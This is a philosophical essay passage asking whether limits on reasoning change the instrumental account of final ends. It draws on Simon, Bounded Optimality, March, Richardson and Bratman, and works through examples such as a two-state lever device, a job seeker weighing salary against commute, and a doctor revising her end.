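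We cannot tell from her choice between the two sums which description is right. But a pattern of choices can rule out particular utility functions. A seller might accept a firm $80,000 straight away when he could safely wait a few days for a better offer, yet choose $90,000 if he had both offers. If he prefers $90,000, waiting has the higher expected utility. If he is indifferent, he has no reason to choose the higher offer. So no utility function that depends only on the price can explain both choices as preferences.

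We can still claim that the seller maximizes if we include his dislike of grubbing in his preferences. Getting $90,000 after holding out for it is then a different outcome from getting $90,000 when someone offers it. Maurice drew the same kind of distinction with his preferences about Rome and mountaineering. If we allow such distinctions, no behavior could show that the seller is not maximizing something. We cannot use the mathematics to decide whether his dislike of grubbing is sensible.

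The description can matter more to other people than to the moderate person herself. Suppose a trustee manages her money and could turn her $1 million into $10 million without risk. If her well-being levels off at $1 million, earning more would do her no good. If it keeps rising and she simply does not want the rest, the trustee could make her better off, but only by giving her something she has turned down. The trustee has to decide whether to serve her well-being or her wishes, and finding a utility function that fits her choices would not settle this.

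## Whether limits on reasoning change the account of ends

Herbert Simon's account of reason does not tell people what they ought to want. Smus's *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon* quotes a 1983 book in which Simon called reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can help people find means to their ends but has little bearing on what the ends should be. Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024) quotes a passage to the same effect, that reasoning about what to do needs values to achieve and facts about the world before it can start. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarizes Simon's theory of organizations as holding that evidence can show whether a means works, but only authority or agreement can validate an end.

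If Simon was right, limits on reasoning change how agents should pursue their ends but not the account of ends itself. Several arguments, some from Simon's own work, suggest that the limits change that account too. They concern whether rationality can favor an end over its opposite, whether an agent needs a complete set of ends before it starts to deliberate, and whether the end an agent works towards is the end by which we judge it.

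### The case that only the means change

Bounded optimality is the clearest example of a theory that accounts for limits on reasoning while staying neutral about ends. Its definition allows any utility function for scoring the programs a machine can run. If we reverse every score, the machine can still run the same programs, but the one that was worst is now the best.

Any program is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history the program could produce in its possible environments, and 0 to every other history. The program then always gets the highest possible score. A mail sorter that drops every letter on the floor is bounded-optimal under a utility function that rewards exactly that, so we cannot call its program bad until we have said what the sorter is for.

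Any pattern of action also counts as perfectly rational under a utility function that rewards it, so the revision inherits this permissiveness from the older ideal. To exclude such contrived utility functions, we would need a view about which ends are sensible, and neither standard contains one.

This argument shows that every program serves some end perfectly, but it doesn't follow that every end has a program that serves it well.

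### An end too big for the machine

A hypothetical device acts once at each tick of a clock. It has no sensors and only two internal states. Its current state determines whether it presses a lever and which state comes next. The designer wants it to press on every third tick and at no other time, and she scores it by the share of ticks on which it does the right thing.

After the first tick, a device with two states must either stay in one or alternate between them. Over a long run it can therefore press always, never or on every second tick. The last column of the table shows the share of available points earned if a correct press earns three points and a correct pause earns one.

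| Program | Share of ticks done right | Score if a correct press counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | **0.67** | 0.40 |
| Press on every second tick | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always press | 0.33 | **0.60** |
| Press on every third tick (needs three states) | 1 | 1 |

When the end is to press the lever every third tick and the points are equal, the best program for the small device never presses it. Adding randomness does not help, because a device that presses with probability r at every tick scores 2/3 − r/3. The device therefore behaves like one whose designer wants nobody to touch the lever, and it would fully meet that designer's standard.

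The limit has not changed what the first designer wants. She still ranks pressing on every third tick above everything else, and she would add a third state if she could. But she now has to specify how bad a missed press is compared with an unwanted one. With three states, the same program is best whether a correct press counts once or three times. With two states, the device should never press if a correct press counts once, and always press if it counts three times.

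It is harder to say that the device itself has the end. Nothing inside it distinguishes the third tick from the others, so it can hardly be working towards pressing at that tick. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for such cases in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, but accepted that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, because they would take too much memory. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong defended a similar claim about highly intelligent agents, restricted to goals of feasible complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

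Memory does strictly limit the ends an agent can store. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ configurations, so it can store at most that many different ends. A utility function that assigned a separate number to every history of 30 yes-or-no observations would need a list of more than a billion entries, and most such lists have no shorter description. But the ends people usually care about have short descriptions, such as "eat as many worms as possible", so the limit may matter less in practice.

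The ceiling also doesn't depend on whether an end is good. A machine can store the reverse of a utility function by adding a minus sign, so if it can store the ranger's end of saving the wolf pack, it needs only one more symbol to store the farmer's end of getting rid of it. The same symmetry holds for how well a machine can serve an end. If the lever's designer wanted a press on every tick except the third, the best program with two states would always press, and it would also score two thirds.

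The device can completely achieve the end of never pressing, but ease alone doesn't make that the end it ought to adopt. A designer can still have a good reason to give a limited agent an end that differs from her own, as a means to hers. For example, the simulated bird ate more worms when it was also rewarded for novelty. So limits can separate the end an agent works towards from the end by which we judge it. This is compatible with Simon's view that reason is instrumental, because the designer's end still comes from something other than reason.

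### Ends without a single ranking

Simon's model seems to threaten the classical account of ends more directly, because it lets an agent have several ends without a scale for comparing them. Economists usually compare such ends with indifference curves, which connect combinations an agent would find equally good. Simon saw these curves as imposing a complete ranking on the payoffs from outside.

But he gives two different explanations for the missing ranking. In one passage he writes of values that "do not have a common denominator", which suggests that no ranking exists. In another he counts the lack of weights among the limits on the agent's knowledge and capabilities, which suggests that a more capable agent would have them. On the second account, the agent's ends may be just as the classical theory describes them, but the agent cannot work out how they compare.

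For example, a job seeker might think that a minute of commuting is worth between $100 and $500 of yearly salary. The table subtracts the cost of the commute from the salary at each of these rates.

| Job | Salary | Commute | Value at $100 a minute | Value at $500 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 20 minutes | $48,000 | $40,000 |
| B | $56,000 | 40 minutes | $52,000 | $36,000 |
| C | $49,000 | 25 minutes | $46,500 | $36,500 |

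A is better than C at both rates, but B is better than A at one rate and worse at the other. She is not indifferent between A and B. If she were, an extra $100 a year for A would make her prefer it. It doesn't, because A is still better than B at only one of the two rates. But her hesitation doesn't show whether she has no ranking of A and B or has one she doesn't know. Someone who would trade a minute for $350, but had not yet worked this out, might hesitate in the same way.

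In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon went further and described the goal of an action as the whole set of constraints it has to satisfy. Suppose each daily bus costs a town $400 and the council has $6,000 a day. The council ends up with 15 buses for $6,000 whether it runs as many as the budget allows or looks for the cheapest way to run 15. Calling the service the goal and the budget a constraint, or the reverse, is therefore partly a matter of emphasis. If the council requires only at least 12 buses at a total cost of at most $6,000, then 12, 13, 14 and 15 buses are all acceptable, and the constraints do not rank them.

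Real organizations may not even have clear constraints. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Banfield (1959) described a study he and Martin Meyerson did of the Chicago Housing Authority. They knew it was one of the best-run housing agencies in the United States, so they expected it to compare courses of action by their consequences. They found that the law stated the agency's objectives too generally to guide anyone, and that the agency's five commissioners never asked exactly what they were trying to achieve. The agency wanted to build as much housing as possible for people with low incomes and to avoid furthering racial segregation. These aims conflicted, and nobody had a way to tell which should take priority.

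More computing power would not have helped the commissioners, because they disagreed with each other and had reason to stay vague. Banfield thought the authority would have destroyed itself at once if it had tried to formulate its ends on racial policy. He agreed with Simon that organizations satisfice in pursuing their stated ends, partly because keeping the organization going usually matters more to them than any of those ends. So the lack of a ranking of ends in Chicago is good evidence against the classical picture of settled ends, but poor evidence that limits on reasoning were the cause.

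A defender of expected utility can try to restore the ranking by giving 1 to every outcome that meets all the constraints and 0 to every other, but this misrepresents most people, because an authority that housed nobody would tie with one that missed its target by a single flat. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed how to develop utility theory without requiring complete preferences. We can picture an agent with incomplete preferences as having several utility functions, like the job seeker's two rates, and ranking one option above another only when it scores higher on all of them.

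An agent like this can end up worse off if it relies only on its preferences. Suppose the job seeker has job A. She may swap it for B, since neither is better, and later swap B for C for the same reason, even though C is worse than A at both rates. To avoid this, she has to remember what she gave up or follow a policy that doesn't come from her preferences alone.

Incomplete ends therefore count against the idea that an agent must have everything ranked before it deliberates, though they do not show that reason can judge ends. The job seeker can use reason to rule out C while A is available, but her ends do not settle whether time matters more than money.

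### Finding out what one wants

An agent may also acquire ends as it goes along. Simon's remark about having to eat cheese to find out how much one likes it combines two possibilities. Eating cheese may reveal a taste the eater already had, or it may give him a new one.

Classical theory can handle uncertainty about one's own tastes by treating them like any other unknown fact. Suppose a shopper thinks a cheese is equally likely to be worth 10 or −14 to him every time he eats it. The first piece is worth −2 on average, so he should refuse it if he will never be able to buy the cheese again. If he can buy a piece in each of ten weeks, he should try it once to find out whether to keep buying it. There is a 50% chance that he will like it and gain 10 in each of the other nine weeks, and otherwise he will stop, so his expected total is −2 + 0.5 × 90 = 43.

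The organization theorist James March, who had written a book with Simon, thought that researchers had neglected uncertainty about future preferences. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) describes a rational choice as two guesses, one about future consequences and one about future preferences. Theories of bounded rationality had changed how researchers treated the first guess, and he wanted to do the same for the second.

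Guessing future preferences is not enough if the choice changes them. Suppose a man dislikes opera, so an evening there is worth 2 less to him than an evening at home. If he goes once, he will acquire a taste for it, and the next evening there will be worth 1 more to him than staying at home. The sum is −2 + 1 = −1, so he should not go. But a utility function has no natural unit, so we can multiply all his later utilities by five without changing any choice he would make with his later tastes. The sum is then −2 + 5 = 3, and he should go. The axioms of expected utility do not determine how to compare his present utilities with his later ones, just as they do not determine how to compare one person's utilities with another's.

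March thought the problem was general. *The Technology of Foolishness*, a summary of his essay of the same name, lists three articles of faith in our society, one of which is that purposes exist before choices. In the essay, he suggested treating goals as hypotheses to test by acting on them. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* concludes that even bounded rationality is an insufficient model because goals are unstable and inconsistent.

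Simon came close to March's view when he discussed social planning in later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, under the heading "designing without final goals". He compared a city planner to an oil painter. Each patch of paint makes a pattern that gives the painter new goals, and these lead to more painting. Chua (2015), in *Design Without Final Goals*, reads Simon as welcoming a design's unintended results and adopting them as new final goals. Banfield had seen something similar in public housing, and borrowed John Dewey's remark that a person sets up a target to make it easier to shoot. A housing program that began as slum clearance might become mainly a way to reform race relations before anyone moved in.

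A defender of the instrumental view can answer these examples in two ways. The first is to deny that the new ends are final. According to TheorizeIt, each goal in Simon's theory of organizations is an end for the goals below it and a means to those above it. The painter who decides to add a red barn may have wanted a good picture all along, with the barn as a means to it. The second is to accept that a final end has changed but deny that reason changed it. Someone who comes to love opera by hearing it has a new end because the music affected him, an explanation David Hume could have accepted.

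Experiments give the first defense some support. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people in three studies to list their objectives for important decisions. The participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant to them, and they rated the missing ones as almost as important as those they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm. People often seem to discover ends they already had but had failed to bring to mind. Still, recognizing a suggested objective is weaker evidence of already having it than thinking of it unprompted, since the suggestion may persuade people to care about something new.

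Whichever way we read them, the findings are awkward for anyone who wants to write down a utility function before deliberating. They also support Simon's conclusion in *Reason in Human Affairs* that people should pursue goals tentative and flexible enough to suit their limited powers of choice. This advice is instrumental if its point is that people who expect to learn more about the world and themselves will regret rigid goals, whatever they turn out to want. Read that way, it is consistent with Simon's view that reason cannot judge ends, even though it looks like a judgment about them.

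### Reasoning about final ends

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that people can change their final ends for reasons. Much of this reasoning is what he calls specification, which replaces a vague end with a more definite version of it.

Suppose a doctor's end is to keep her patients alive, and she wants this for its own sake. A dying patient refuses a treatment that would give him another month in the hospital. After thinking about it, she concludes that her end is to keep patients alive for as long as they want treatment. The new end is not a means to the old one, since it will sometimes lead to an earlier death. She can also defend the revision, so it is more than a change of mood. The new end fits her commitment to being honest with patients and respecting their decisions, and it explains why she never wanted to treat people by force.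 If she had narrowed the end to keeping patients alive unless treatment is inconvenient, it would have fitted her other commitments badly.

A follower of Hume will reply that respect for patients was already one of her ends. On this account, she found that two of her ends conflicted and gave up part of one for the sake of the other, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning.

The reply works if the doctor already had a settled view of how much each end mattered and only had to apply it. But like the job seeker, she may have had no such view, and may never have had to think about it before the conflict. Richardson holds that we can deliberate well without a common scale by looking for the version of our ends that fits together best, which may mean changing any of them. The doctor could have decided instead that respect for patients does not extend to refusing a simple treatment. If every end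 can be revised in light of the others, there is no fixed set of ends by which to judge everything else.

Making one's ends coherent is demanding, but coherence does little to restrict what those ends are. A loyal gangster, for example, may want to protect his family and obey his boss, find that these ends conflict, and specify them by settling on a version of loyalty that fits well with his other ambitions. To criticize the result, we would have to appeal to something he doesn't care about.

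### Plans that close off options

Limited agents also make commitments. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need plans because they cannot deliberate about everything at the moment of action and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later choices. A plan is usually partial at first. Someone might decide to spend a week in Lisbon in May and leave the flights and hotel for later. She then has to work out how to get there, and the plan rules out conflicting options, such as a course in Oslo that week. A perfect maximizer would exclude nothing in advance and would keep comparing Lisbon with Oslo.

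Constantly reconsidering a plan would waste a person's time. Suppose someone has planned a trip, and on an ordinary day there is a 5% chance that another trip would be better by 10 points, even after the cancellation fee. Reconsidering takes time and effort worth 1 point but would gain her only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average, so she should stick to her plan. If an airline strike raises the chance to 30%, the average gain rises to 3 points, and she should reconsider. Even with a sensible habit, she will sometimes miss a better trip. Bratman judges the decision not to reconsider by whether the underlying habit is reasonable, much as Russell and Subramanian judge a program by its average score across the choices it will face.

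Once she has the plan, she treats getting to Lisbon as an end and looks for means to it. This does not mean that her decision has given her a new reason to go. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, considers the thought that a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone. The would-be murderer could do so if deciding on an end were enough to create reasons for the means. Bratman also denied that people can create reasons merely by forming an intention. On his account, a plan shapes what we later deliberate about, but whether it was a good plan still depends on the desires and beliefs behind it.

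So far, plans have been means to an agent's ends. When those ends are incomplete, plans can also help settle them. The job seeker can avoid ending up with job C if she takes job A and resolves to leave only for something better at both of her rates. She then turns down B because of this resolution, since her preferences don't rank A above B. By sticking with A, she has in effect put a short commute ahead of a higher salary, although she never found that the commute mattered more. Someone choosing a career or deciding whether to have children may in this way settle much of what she will care about.

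Her plan gives her a priority she lacked when she started to deliberate, but it is doubtful that reason supplied it. She had good reason to make some plan and keep to it, but no reason to favor A over B. Someone who thinks reason never judges ends can therefore regard her decision as useful but arbitrary.

### What a follower of Hume would have to concede

Someone who holds that reason never judges ends can therefore accept nearly all of this. The lever device shows that a small machine may be unable to hold or serve an end. The housing authority had not ranked its ends, the opera-goer acquired a new taste, and the job seeker settled her priorities by sticking to a choice. These are facts about which ends an agent has, how fully it has ranked them and when it acquired them, and none is a reason to prefer an end to its opposite.

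Richardson's argument should worry a Humean, because it concerns reasons and not only causes. If the doctor was right to revise her end, and no other fixed end required the revision, then reason did judge one of her final ends. An extreme Humean, who thinks that no combination of preferences is irrational, can deny that the revision was more rational than leaving the conflict alone. A moderate Humean accepts that some combinations are irrational, so she must agree that reason can require a person to change something. She can still insist that reason doesn't determine what to change, but the doctor's case suggests that some changes are easier to defend than others.

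This argument depends little on limits on reasoning. An agent with unlimited time and memory could foresee every possible conflict among its ends, including the one raised by the dying patient's refusal, and settle each beforehand. It would still have to decide which ends take priority, and faster calculation would not settle that. Limits on reasoning explain why people set these priorities late and piecemeal, often when a patient is already waiting for an answer.

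Bratman's argument, by contrast, depends heavily on limits, because an agent without them could reconsider every decision every morning and would need plans mainly to coordinate with others or to fill gaps in its preferences. But the argument poses very little challenge to a Humean account of ends.

Even if Richardson is right, his kind of reasoning may not settle disputes between people. The ranger and the farmer could each spend a year examining their ends. The ranger might decide that she cares about the wolves only as part of a healthy valley, and the farmer might decide that he wants his sheep safe and has nothing against wolves elsewhere. They might then find that they agree, or they might still vote on opposite sides even though each has a coherent set of ends.
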